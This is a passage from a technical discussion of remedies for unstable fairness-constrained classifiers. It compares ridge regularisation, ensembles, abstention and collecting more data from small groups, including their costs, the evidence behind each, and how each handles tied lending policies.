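| Remedy | What it steadies | Main costs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge term | Parameters and scores, and often labels and fairness scores | Up to 1.5 points of accuracy on Adult; made one fair method much less fair | A proof for fairness requirements that don't depend on the training data; one experiment with three fair methods |
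| Ensemble | Fairness scores, and labels when most models agree | Many models to train; often some loss of fairness | 13 data sets for fairness scores, but fewer for individual scores |
| Abstention | The decisions the ensemble still makes | Leaves cases to someone else; can widen gaps among the rest | Nine tasks, none with a fairness intervention |
| More data from small groups | The measured gap, and penalties or constraints that use it | Collecting the data; doesn't make an unstable type of model stable | Mostly theory |

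A ridge term is the remedy that requires the least computation, since the bank still trains only one model. Differential privacy also limits the effect of each record, but in the experiments on COMPAS it often reduced accuracy far more.

When a penalty relies on a small group's average, more data from that group addresses the cause of the instability. In the earlier example with two features, increasing group B from 500 to 1,000 people would reduce the spread of the weights under a very strong penalty from about 0.045 to 0.032. The closest evidence from real data is the earlier experiment by Oesterling and colleagues, who did the reverse by deleting most of a small group's data.

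Feffer and colleagues suggest collecting more features as well as more records, provided that the new features don't correlate with group membership. Their argument is about fairness, not stability, and extra features can make a penalised model less stable, as the second feature did in the example above.

The remedies also handle ties differently. The strict and lenient lending policies, for example, were tied but disagreed about 120 of 200 people. If half the models in an ensemble followed each policy, a majority vote would be close to a coin flip for all 120, and an ensemble that abstains would leave them all without a decision. More data would help only if one policy were slightly better in the population. A ridge term combined with a convex fairness limit would avoid the tie.
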